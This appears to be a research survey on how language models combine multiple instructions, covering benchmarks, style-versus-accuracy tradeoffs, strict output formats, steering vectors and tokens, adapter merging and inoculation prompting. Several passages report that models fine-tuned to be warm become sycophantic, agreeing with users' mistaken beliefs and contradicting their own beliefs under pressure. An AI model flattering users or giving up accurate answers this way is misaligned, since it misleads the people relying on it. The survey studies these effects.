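The prompts in ComplexConstraints are closer to ordinary work. For *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 75 prompts with a total of 1,559 requirements, about 21 per prompt. In an example from Surge AI's announcement of the benchmark, the model has to write a restaurant's weekly staff schedule that covers languages, days off and training, and doesn't assign pork preparation to staff whose religion forbids pork. Many requirements apply only under certain conditions or depend on an earlier step, so the prompts mix separable and chained combinations.

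In June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best joint success, at 40.4%. By late November, Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmark page listed Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 73.7% and GPT 6 Astra at 70.8%. If the scoring has stayed the same and failures are independent, the best model's per-instruction success rose from about 95.7% to 98.5%, so the new leader fails about a third as many instructions as the June leader did.

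Using a language model as the grader may inflate the scores. Kutomanov reports that when Harada and colleagues compared grading methods on prompts with ten instructions, a language model put joint success at 65.7% and a program put it at 21.3%. Mehta and colleagues reduced this risk by testing the grader on each requirement, using an answer that the requirement's author had graded by hand. The author then edited the answer to reverse the correct verdict and checked that the grader's verdict changed too.

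They also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning on about 900 expert-written prompts, with 10 to 40 requirements each. The reward was the share of requirements that an answer met. These are the results in per cent:

| Test | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld ComplexConstraints prompts | per-instruction success | 57.9 | 73.4 |
| AdvancedIF | joint success | 28.2 | 36.6 |
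| MultiChallenge | joint success | 41.1 | 51.2 |

On the withheld prompts, the trained model did about as well as a Qwen3 model without this training and with roughly 60 times as many parameters (73.9%). It probably still seldom met every requirement in a prompt, since each prompt had about 20. Before training, the model answered one scheduling task by writing "NEED COVERAGE" for every shift. Afterwards, it wrote a complete schedule and marked only the shifts that could not be fully staffed.

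The training prompts were all single requests, but the largest gain came in conversations. On the part of MultiChallenge that tests whether a model still follows instructions from earlier turns, success rose from 23.6% to 45.7%. Mehta and colleagues suggest that keeping track of many requirements is the same skill whether they arrive together or one by one.

The experiment was a single training run, so the exact gains are uncertain. It had no control group trained on the same requirements one at a time, so the model may have become better at combining requirements, better at meeting each one, or just less likely to give up. The research took place at Surge AI, which has a commercial interest in the value of expert-written data.

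## Tests of whether a requested style changes the accuracy of an answer

An explanation of the tides in pirate speech can appear to follow both instructions but contain more mistakes than a plain explanation. To measure this, researchers ask a model the same questions with and without the style, then score accuracy and style separately. The drop in accuracy is the share of plain answers that are correct minus the share of styled answers that are correct.

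The style score is necessary because a model that ignores the style request loses no accuracy. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in plain English. When asked for pirate speech, it answers 85 correctly but uses pirate speech in only 50 of its answers. Overall accuracy falls by five points. But if 45 of the 50 answers still in plain English are correct, the same 90% as before, then only 40 of the 50 pirate answers are correct. Accuracy in pirate speech is therefore 80%, ten points lower than in plain English.

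Accuracy can even rise while joint success falls. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) counted a response to a maths problem as a joint success only if it gave the right number in the language of the problem. Switching the language of the prompt sometimes raised accuracy, but it always lowered joint success.

A fair comparison also has to account for other changes that come with the style. A style request makes the prompt longer and may make the answer shorter. If the style comes from fine-tuning, the fine-tuning itself may reduce accuracy.

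### Models trained to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, used GPT-4o to make ChatGPT's responses in 1,617 conversations with users warmer without changing their content. They fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. These included factual questions, so the models had been trained on the combination of a factual question and a warm answer.

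The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on all four tests: 8.6 points more on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The gap also depended on what else the user wrote:

| Question | Additional errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| As in the original test | 7.4 points |
| With a statement of emotion | 8.9 |
| With a statement of sadness | 11.9 |
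| With admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| With a mistaken belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| With a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the averages for ordinary questions.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the gap. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The warm models did about as well as the originals on school maths and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

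For their most important control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations, with the responses rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so training on these conversations does not necessarily make a model less accurate.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the comparison also needs a neutral control, trained on the original responses with no change of tone. They assembled 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models with about 8 billion parameters. The table shows changes in accuracy, in points, on three of the tests:

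| Model | Training | Trivia | Misconceptions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | neutral | −2 | −9 | −2 |
| | warm | −6 | −9 | −3 |
| Qwen3 | neutral | −5 | −9 | −3 |
| | warm | −9 | −6 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | neutral | −14 | −3 | −10 |
| | warm | −5 | −2 | −9 |

Averaged over the nine comparisons, accuracy fell by 6.3 points after neutral training and 5.9 after warm training. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions. But this doesn't explain why the cold models of Ibrahim and colleagues kept their accuracy. Those models were much larger, and small models may lose accuracy from any training on such data. A cold style may also improve accuracy, which would offset the loss from training. Training one large model on neutral, warm and cold versions of the same responses would help to distinguish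 these explanations.

Shi and colleagues also built a set of 4,803 examples from the training portions of datasets that resemble the tests. Warm training on these examples changed the three scores by at most 3 points. Training data that pairs a warm tone with correct answers may therefore prevent most of the loss. But this experiment had no neutral version, so training on similar questions could have offset a loss of accuracy caused by the warm tone.

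Warmth had a clearer effect on honesty, which Shi and colleagues measured by checking whether models contradicted their own beliefs under pressure. In all six comparisons, a uniformly warm model was less honest than one trained on the same prompts with a tone chosen for each topic. In the larger dataset, though, neutral training produced the least honest models.

### Warmth and personas requested in the prompt

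A developer can also ask for warmth in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model for it. When Ibrahim and colleagues did this with three models, accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than after fine-tuning. Still, one model's accuracy fell by up to 14 points when users stated mistaken beliefs.

Shi and colleagues found that asking GPT-4o mini to be warm lowered its trivia score from 73.2% to 62.0%. Some of this drop could come from exact-match scoring, which may reject a correct answer surrounded by friendly words. A prompt that reserved warmth for emotional content gave the highest trivia score. With Llama 3.1 8B, the general request for warmth raised the maths score from 39.0% to 64.6% but halved the medical reasoning score. The baseline prompt asked for direct answers, so the longer, warmer prompt may have led the model to write out more of its maths reasoning.

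Personas also produce mixed results. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested 12 persona prompts on six models. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest personas and to 66.3% with the longest. On a test of open-ended answers, the personas improved scores for writing, role-play and extracting information, but lowered them for coding and, slightly, for maths.

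In one example, a model without a persona correctly gave the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. When given the persona of a maths expert, it miscounted the outcomes. An association between the persona and ignorance cannot explain the mistake, since the persona was an expert.

Other researchers found less harm. In *Cognitive Enhancement* (2026), role-play usually raised or lowered MMLU scores by a few per cent. In *Principled Personas* (2025), expert personas usually helped or made no difference, but irrelevant details such as a name or a favourite colour often lowered performance. A test of pirate speech should therefore include an irrelevant instruction as a control, to show whether any loss of accuracy comes from the style or just from the extra text.

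Some loss of accuracy may be what the user wants. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) found that graduate personas scored higher on MMLU than college-student personas, which scored higher than high-school-student personas. A model that plays a schoolchild and gets a university question wrong may be portraying the character faithfully. But playing a character does not remove the model's knowledge. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026), models in character often used facts the character could not have known.

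### Strict output formats

A required format may leave a model no room to reason. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, asked five models for answers in prose or in formats that a program can read, such as JSON, which stores information in labelled fields. These are the results for four of them on school maths, in per cent:

| Model | Correct in prose | Correct in JSON | Correct in JSON with specified fields | JSON answers that could not be parsed |
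|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 | 60.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 | 22.8 |

Tam and colleagues argue that parsing errors are not the main cause of the losses. But if the errors in the last column come from the prompts with specified fields, they could account for most of Claude's and Llama's losses. GPT-3.5 lost 27 points with almost no parsing errors, so its result is the best evidence of a real effect.

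The order of the fields explains one of the failures. In a task that required joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 always put the answer before the reasoning when the software enforced JSON, so it had to answer before working anything out. Models lost almost no accuracy when they answered in prose first and then converted the answer to the required format. On some classification tasks, which need little reasoning, a strict format improved accuracy.

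Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, blamed the prompts. Kurt works at .txt, which makes software for enforcing formats and so has a commercial interest in the result. In one of the prompts that Tam and colleagues used, the instruction was to "use the tool", with no mention of JSON or of the fields required. Kurt wrote a clearer prompt with a worked example and a field for reasoning before the answer, then tested Llama 3 8B again:

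| Task | Format not enforced | Format enforced |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

This shows that enforcing a format need not reduce accuracy, but it doesn't fully test whether requesting one does. In the last-letters task, the prompt asked for JSON in both columns. Kurt's best result on that task with a prose format was 68%, but that prompt also differed in other ways. The test had only 150 questions, so a four-point gap is six answers.

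The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since in both sets of experiments models did well when they could reason before answering. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) use this finding in a method that lets a model reason freely and enforces the format only afterwards. Many current models already reason before the visible answer, so a strict format probably reduces their accuracy less.

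A style can also interfere with reasoning if the model has to reason in that style. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) found that making models reason in the user's language lowered accuracy, though less so for larger models.

A format can change a model's answer even when the task involves no reasoning. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's Fable never named cerulean when asked for a colour in chat, but always did in JSON. Any colour is a correct answer to that question, so the change did not make the model less accurate.

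### Simple language

A simple register might not be able to convey everything in a technical answer. For example, someone explaining the tides to a young child may leave out the sun. That explanation is incomplete but not false, so its score depends on whether the grader penalises omissions. Multiple-choice tests can't detect such omissions, because the letter of the right option is the same in any register.

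Models often fail to adopt the requested style. In *The Accuracy, Robustness, and Readability of LLM-Generated Sustainability-Related Word Definitions* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B wrote definitions at a college reading level even when asked to make them understandable to a ten-year-old. *RephQA* (2025) asked for health answers at about a fifth-grade level and scored accuracy and readability separately. The models adjusted the difficulty of their language but did not reliably reach the requested level.

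*Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that methods for making existing texts easier to read often introduce mistakes and omissions. Simple language may not be the cause, because the model may just be bad at simplifying. To test this, experts could write answers in the same register and at the same length as the model's. If the experts' answers are complete and correct, the content can be expressed accurately in that register.

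### Separating the possible causes

Length is the easiest cause to isolate because an experimenter can set it directly. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained a model to write short Korean answers without lists. The typical answer shrank from at least 1,329 characters to 152. In answers about securities, required warnings, such as the warning that investors may lose their capital, became about 22 percentage points less common.

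Han then set the answer length for both the original and the trained model. At 200 characters or fewer, the two models gave the warnings about equally often, and at 400 or more the gap was only 3 to 5 points. Most of the drop in warnings therefore came from shorter answers, although Han can't confirm from the records which model produced each set of answers.

Very short answers also leave less room for reasoning, but longer answers are not always more accurate. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) tested large models on problems where they usually do worse than small ones. The large models got 66.5% right with brief answers, which was better than with their usual, longer answers. They got 61.7% right when they could give only the final answer.

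Response length explains little of the drop in accuracy that Ibrahim and colleagues found. They suggest that people often avoid contradicting others when they want to seem warm, so a model trained on human conversations learns warmth and agreement together. This fits the larger drops when users were sad or stated mistaken beliefs. But accuracy also fell on trivia questions where the user stated no belief to agree with, so agreement cannot be the whole cause.

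Another possibility is that human raters prefer warm answers to correct ones and that models learn this preference during preference training. Two recent studies cast doubt on this explanation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared three model families after each stage of training and found that sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, arises mainly in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the signals in preference data are mixed but largely appropriate.

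If association is the cause, a register with no link to error or agreement should barely reduce accuracy. *TEMPER* (2026) provides some evidence for this by changing the style of the question instead of the answer. Emotional wording of maths problems lowered accuracy by about 3 points, while archaic wording had no effect. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models tested, predicted the two versions about equally well, so unfamiliar language alone did not cause the loss.

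*Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) tested eight models on 400 real cases, each written in six registers. The patient's register had no substantive effect on the diagnoses, even though the models' wording moved towards it. But the models received all the medical facts in standard terms, and nobody asked them to answer in a particular register.

*Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models* (2026) trained small models to write like Shakespeare, which is closer to the pirate example. One model's style score rose from 0.03 to 0.79 out of 5, and its MMLU score rose from 40.3% to 45.5%. Another's style score rose from 0.01 to 1.73, with almost no change on MMLU. The training did not damage the models' knowledge, but the style was weak, and MMLU does not test whether an explanation in Shakespearean English is correct. In a direct test, models would give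 the same factual explanations in plain, archaic, pirate and warm language, at equal length, and experts would check the content.

### Personas with traits that rarely occur together

Associations in the pretraining text could also make some combinations of traits hard for a model to portray. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) used survey data to find traits that make each other less likely, such as being politically liberal and supporting higher military spending. The study then had models write opinions as people who had such traits together.

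The models were 9.7% less steerable towards personas whose traits rarely occur together than towards ones whose traits usually do. They sometimes gave the stereotypical opinion instead of the requested one, such as opposing military spending when asked to write as a liberal who supports it. Models tuned with human feedback were easier to steer but expressed a narrower range of views. The lower steerability would be expected if the independence assumption behind the product formula fails for rare combinations of traits. But a combination that is rare in surveys may not be rare in pretraining text, and the models are now old.

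Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, found a related problem in newer models. They asked eight models for one of 13 styles at a time, kept the answers at similar lengths, and had another model compare them with neutral answers. On everyday topics, most of the models gave less professional answers when asked to be friendly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judging model found the friendly answer more professional than the neutral one in only 37.6% of comparisons.

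Cho and colleagues tried to restore the lost quality with additional instructions, steering vectors and two kinds of fine-tuning, but this often weakened the style they originally requested. They attribute the conflict to the words and content that express each style. A casual phrase can make an answer friendlier but less professional, no matter how often the two qualities occur together in the training text.

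## Evidence from inside the model on how instructions combine

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, called activations, which every layer modifies. If "talk like a pirate" always shifted these numbers in one direction and "be brief" shifted them in another, a model could follow both instructions by adding the two shifts. Researchers can measure such shifts and add them artificially to see what the model writes. Most of this work needs access to a model's internals, so nearly all of it uses open models with at most 14 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the strongest current models.

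### Turning an instruction into a vector

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, computed steering vectors for instructions about format, length and particular words. They took a set of *N* requests, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi", and wrote a second version of each that included the instruction. Let *h*ᵢ be the activations at one layer for the last token of request *i*, and *h*ᵢ⁺ the activations when the request includes the instruction. The average difference is:

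*v* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*h*ᵢ⁺ − *h*ᵢ)

Averaging removes most of what is specific to footballers and keeps what the instruction adds across requests. Stolfo and colleagues scaled *v* to length 1 to get a direction *u*. While the model generated an answer to a new request, they added *c* · *u* to the activations *h* at that layer. For format instructions, they chose *c* so that the activations moved as far along *u* as they do on average when the prompt contains the instruction.

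The experiments covered four models with up to 9 billion parameters. Without any instruction in the prompt, about 10% of answers met a format requirement by accident, and steering vectors raised this to about 30%. With written instructions alone, between 60% and 90% of answers met it. A single vector therefore reproduces only part of the effect of a written instruction. Length was easier to control. Asked for a film plot, Phi-3 wrote 324 words without steering, 81 with a brevity vector at strength 20, and 23 at strength 40.

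Vectors for "do not use this word" made the word more likely, apparently because they mainly represented the word and not the prohibition. Subtracting the vector for including the word worked better for excluding it.

Stolfo and colleagues also steered Phi-3 towards two instructions at once, pairing format with length, and lower case with a forbidden word. Adherence to each instruction improved, but this doesn't show how often a single answer met both. Because earlier attempts to merge vectors had mostly failed, they inserted each vector at the layer where it worked best on its own, rather than adding the two together.

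### Why the angle between two vectors matters

Suppose *u* and *w* are directions of length 1 for two instructions, and an experimenter adds *a* · *u* + *b* · *w* at the same layer. If *θ* is the angle between them, the total shift along *u* is:

*a* + *b* · cos *θ*

When the directions are perpendicular, cos *θ* is 0 and the second vector leaves the shift along *u* unchanged. *ORBIT* (2026) gives examples of vectors that are not perpendicular. The cosine between the vectors for "concise" and "expert" was −0.45, so adding both at equal strength leaves only 55% of the intended shift towards conciseness. For "casual" and "empathetic" it was 0.46, so adding both pushes the model 46% too far in each direction. The vectors also differed in length, so the longer one can dominate the sum.

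Language and conciseness come closer to combining separably. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026), their vectors were nearly perpendicular, and adding one did not overwrite the other. The angle alone is weak evidence of separability, because activations have thousands of dimensions, where even two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Later layers also transform the sum nonlinearly, so two vectors can interfere there even if they don't overlap where the experimenter adds them.

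Steering usually works less well when vectors are added together. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) compared several ways of applying two vectors at once, and all of them weakened the traits by at least 15%. One trait often dominated, and many outputs were somewhat incoherent. Applying the vectors at different layers, as Stolfo and colleagues did, seemed to make the text less coherent than adding both at the same layer.

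### A trained token for "and"

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, intervened at the model's input rather than in the middle of the model. They compressed each of 15 behaviours, such as answering in Spanish or in 10 to 50 words, into one artificial token placed after the user's question. They kept the model's weights frozen and adjusted only the numbers representing the token, until the model's predictions with the token matched its predictions with the written instruction.

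They then froze these tokens too and trained one more for "and". Each input was a question followed by two behaviour tokens with the "and" token between them, for example Spanish, "and", 10 to 50 words. The target was the model's own predictions when both instructions were written out. Training used pairs drawn from 11 of the behaviours. The other four (German, title case, 70 to 90 words and three sentences) had their own tokens but never appeared in a training pair. The withheld group contains the combinations that include at least one of these four.

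These are the rates of joint success for Qwen3-8B, in per cent, averaged over the possible orders of the behaviours:

| Method | Two, trained group | Two, withheld group | Three, trained group | Three, withheld group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Merged adapters | 81.5 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 17.6 |
| Tokens side by side | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 |
| Tokens joined by the ordinary word "and" | 82.9 | 66.4 | 68.8 | 47.1 |
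| Tokens joined by the trained "and" | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
| Trained "and" plus plain instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 |
| Summed steering vectors | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The withheld pairs must be harder than the others, so the drop in every method's score on them doesn't by itself show that the methods generalise badly. Plain instructions lost 18.9 points on the withheld pairs, even though they involved no training on pairs in this experiment. Qwen3-8B followed the withheld group's four behaviours 81.6% of the time when each was written out alone, compared with 94.8% for the other 11. Some of the pairs are also awkward, such as title case in German, which has its own rules for capitals.

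Tokens placed side by side lost 19.2 points, almost exactly the 18.9-point loss that the group's difficulty predicts. Tokens joined by the trained "and" token lost only 14.0 points, so there is no sign that this token was limited to the pairs it was trained on. Compared with placing tokens side by side, the "and" token cut failures by about half in the trained group and by about two fifths in the withheld group.

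Radevski and colleagues trained a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each behaviour and then merged the adapters. The merged adapters lost 36.7 points, 17.8 more than plain instructions. They had no more training on one pair than on another, so their extra loss can't come from missing training on the withheld pairs. Either the adapters for the four harder behaviours were weak on their own, or merging damaged them more than the others. The separately trained controllers in CompMCTG, by contrast, did depend on which combinations occurred in training.

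Two behaviour tokens interfered with each other when placed side by side, but combined about as well as independent instructions would when joined by the trained "and". With one token at a time, Qwen3-8B succeeded 94.7% of the time on the 11 behaviours used in pairs, so two independent tokens would both succeed about 90% of the time. Pairs succeeded 90.9% of the time with the trained "and" and 81.3% without it.

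The order of the tokens mattered too. When two tokens were side by side, their two orders differed by 25 points on average, compared with about 5 points when the trained "and" joined them. A sum is the same in any order, so the model was not simply adding the effects of neighbouring tokens.

The trained "and" also worked for three behaviours, although it had joined only two in training. Adding sets of three to its training made no real difference to success on withheld sets of three with Qwen3-8B, and lowered success from 68.0% to 63.9% with Qwen3-14B. In Skill-Mix, by contrast, training on triples helped. But with four behaviours, success on Qwen3-14B fell to 53.5%, below the 64.4% for plain instructions, and varied by 60 points depending on the order of the behaviours.

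The trained "and" did not consistently beat plain instructions either. Across seven models, the difference on withheld pairs ranged from 5.1 points in its favour to 2.5 points against it. Using the trained "and" together with plain instructions matched or beat plain instructions alone on all seven.

Radevski and colleagues suggest that the token has learned a distinct function of composing behaviours. Its embedding doesn't resemble that of any ordinary word, but this is weak evidence because the training penalised any similarity to the behaviour tokens. The token was also trained to reproduce the same model's responses to two written instructions. The experiment therefore shows that a single added token is enough to bring out an ability to combine instructions that the frozen model already had, and that the token works for behaviours it was never trained to join.

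### Adding adapters

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, compared adding adapters with adding vectors. They trained separate adapters to make a model answer with elaborate analogies, in bullet points or in ornate, archaic language. The ornate register is a close relative of pirate speech. Each adapter *k* changes the model's weights by Δ*W*ₖ, and the simplest way to combine them is to add the changes, each multiplied by a strength *s*ₖ between 0 and 1:

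Δ*W* = Σₖ *s*ₖ Δ*W*ₖ

They also turned the adapters into steering vectors by measuring how a layer's activations begin to change as each strength rises from zero. If *h*(*s*) is the layer's output at strengths *s*, then:

*h*(*s*) ≈ *h*(0) + Σₖ *s*ₖ · ∂*h*/∂*s*ₖ

The vectors are the derivatives averaged over many prompts. The approximation is good when the activations change in proportion to the strengths, and worse when the adapters' effects are nonlinear or interact.

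The table shows how often a classifier detected each requested behaviour, in per cent, averaged over three models:

| Method | Analogies | Bullet points | Ornate language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters added together | 74.2 | 94.3 | 66.1 | 78.2 |
| Adapters added with trained corrections | 74.8 | 94.4 | 70.6 | 79.9 |
| Vectors derived from added adapters | 20.2 | 63.5 | 44.2 | 42.6 |
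| Vectors derived from corrected adapters | 19.8 | 65.9 | 53.6 | 46.4 |
| Ordinary mean-difference vectors | 2.1 | 42.9 | 37.3 | 27.4 |

These figures are success rates for each instruction separately, and they include prompts where only one behaviour was active. If the behaviours succeeded independently at the rates in the first row, all three would appear together in about 46% of answers. The classifiers checked only style, so a high score doesn't mean the user got what they asked for. For example, one of the training answers for analogies responds to a request for a password program by describing an eight-layer sandwich.

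The trained corrections are a rare direct use of the product formula. For each combination, Kunda and colleagues trained extra weights to make the merged model's next-token probabilities match the product of the separate adapters' effects. They computed this target from the single adapters alone, so they didn't need written answers that combined the behaviours. Average success rose by 3 points on Qwen2.5-VL and 2.2 on Mistral, and did not change on Gemma. The gains may be small because plain addition already came close to the product, or because the corrections were hard to learn.

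The gap between adapters and vectors is harder to interpret, because the adapters acted on every layer and the vectors on only one. When Kunda and colleagues applied vectors at every layer, the average rose from 64.7% to 81.2% on Qwen, fairly close to the 92.4% for merged adapters. On Mistral it fell from 42.5% to 35.4%, and on Gemma it rose only from 32.0% to 34.3%, both about half the merged adapters' average or less. On Gemma, the single-layer vector for analogies almost never produced an analogy, and the scored prompts included some where it was the only vector applied. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from vectors that fail even when used alone.

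Adding adapters worked better here than in the experiment by Radevski and colleagues, who randomly dropped some of each adapter's weights and then averaged the adapters. The averaging may have weakened each behaviour, since dropping weights made little difference when Kunda and colleagues added the adapters at full strength. Strict requirements, such as an exact range of words, are also harder to satisfy than a general style.

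### Learning one of two traits that always occur together

In all of these experiments, each behaviour had its own training examples. Training a model on two traits that always occur together is a harder test of whether it represents them separately. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to school maths questions so that every answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on these answers, GPT-4.1 also answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capital letters.

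They then repeated the training but added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." to every prompt. When they removed the instruction for the test, the model answered in English but still often in capitals. When the training prompts instead included "You always capitalize your responses.", the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. Tan and colleagues call the method inoculation prompting.

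Their explanation is that a model learns mainly from text to which it assigned a low probability. When the prompt asks for Spanish, Spanish answers are already likely, so training does little to make them more likely in general. Capitals are still unlikely, so the model learns to use them. In the product formula, the prompt supplies the factor for Spanish and training supplies the factor for capitals.

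A further experiment by Tan and colleagues supports this. They taught Qwen2.5-7B that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob." then worked about as well as the explicit instruction to speak Spanish. The prompt "You are Alice." had a weaker effect, and it remains unclear why.

The separation is less clean than these results suggest. On GPT-4.1, the Spanish instruction also reduced the learning of capitals. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and found that the outcome depended heavily on the training method. The table shows how much of the usual learning of capitals survived when the training prompt asked for Spanish:

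| Source of the Spanish answers | Training method | Capitals retained |
|---|---|---|
| Translations of English answers | Grant and colleagues' method, learning from prompts and answers | 35% |
| Translations of English answers | The same method, learning from answers only | 92% |
| Translations of English answers | Tan and colleagues' method | 98% |
| Written by the model in Spanish | Grant and colleagues' method, learning from prompts and answers | 3% |
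| Written by the model in Spanish | Tan and colleagues' method | 58% |

Asking for Spanish during training almost completely blocked the model from learning to use Spanish in every case. An irrelevant sentence about the speed of light blocked neither Spanish nor capitals, so the effect depends on what the instruction says. Grant and colleagues never found that asking for capitals blocked only capitals. Even with Tan and colleagues' method, asking for capitals during training cut the score for Spanish from 99.3 to 21.5 out of 100, and Grant and colleagues could not explain why the original experiment had come out differently.

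Models can thus separate two traits that always occur together, but they don't do so reliably. Spanish and capitals are also an easy case, since pretraining contains plenty of each without the other. Although none of these studies tested it, the method might help a developer whose training data contains factual answers only in plain English. If the prompts for those answers explicitly asked for plain English, the model might be less likely to learn that plain English is part of answering a factual question, and might switch to pirate speech more readily.

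The blocked trait remains in the model. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models on foreign-language answers in capitals, with a prompt that asked for capitals. They then tried many other prompts and measured how often capitals came back. The best predictor was how closely a prompt's activations resembled those from the training prompts, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.92. Similarity in meaning between the texts was a poor predictor, with correlations of −0.24 and −0.19, perhaps because a prompt that forbids capitals is close in meaning to one that asks for them.

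Kwon and colleagues point out that their evidence is correlational, but it suggests why a model might use a register with some requests and not others. Two prompts that look different to a reader can put the model in nearly the same state, and a trait learned with one will then appear with the other.

### What addition reveals about ordinary prompts

When adding two vectors produces both behaviours, the later layers must be able to use both shifts at once. This does not show that the model adds the same shifts when given two written instructions. It could instead store each instruction at its own position in the prompt and attend to each as needed while generating text. Format vectors have a weaker effect than written instructions, which suggests that written instructions involve more than a single shift.

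When adding vectors fails, the result is even less informative. Summed vectors produced both behaviours in 1.6% of Qwen3-8B's answers in the trained group, while the same model followed the same pairs of written instructions 90.7% of the time. The steered answers scored 1.1 out of 5 for quality, so the vectors had damaged the model's writing as a whole, perhaps because they were too strong or applied at the wrong layer.

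Adding a vector can fail to produce even a single register that the model easily learns through fine-tuning. When Grant and colleagues added a pirate vector to Qwen3-4B, the model scored 0.1 out of 100 for pirate speech, but it scored 95.2 after fine-tuning on pirate answers. Someone who saw only the vector result would have concluded that the model had no usable representation of pirate speech.

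Changing the prompt and measuring the probabilities of responses gives more direct evidence about prompting. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) represents a model by the log probabilities it gives to a fixed set of responses. It found that the combined effect of two prompt changes, one for step-by-step reasoning and one involving repetition, was roughly the sum of their separate effects, as the product formula predicts. But neither change sets a register, and part of the evidence is a two-dimensional plot of the directions in which the separate changes move the models, which would not show interactions in other directions.

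*Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) tested the same idea on AI agents by adding components such as retrieval, planning and reasoning instead of instructions. Across 12 models and five pairs of components, the predicted and measured shifts in behaviour had a median cosine of 0.90 and were almost equal in length. Some pairs fitted less well. For example, replanning and thinking together moved the agents only 74% as far as the sum predicted. The match was also weaker on two harder sets of tasks, with median cosines of 0.81 for repairing software and 0.63 for acting in a simulated household, where each action depends on the results of earlier ones.
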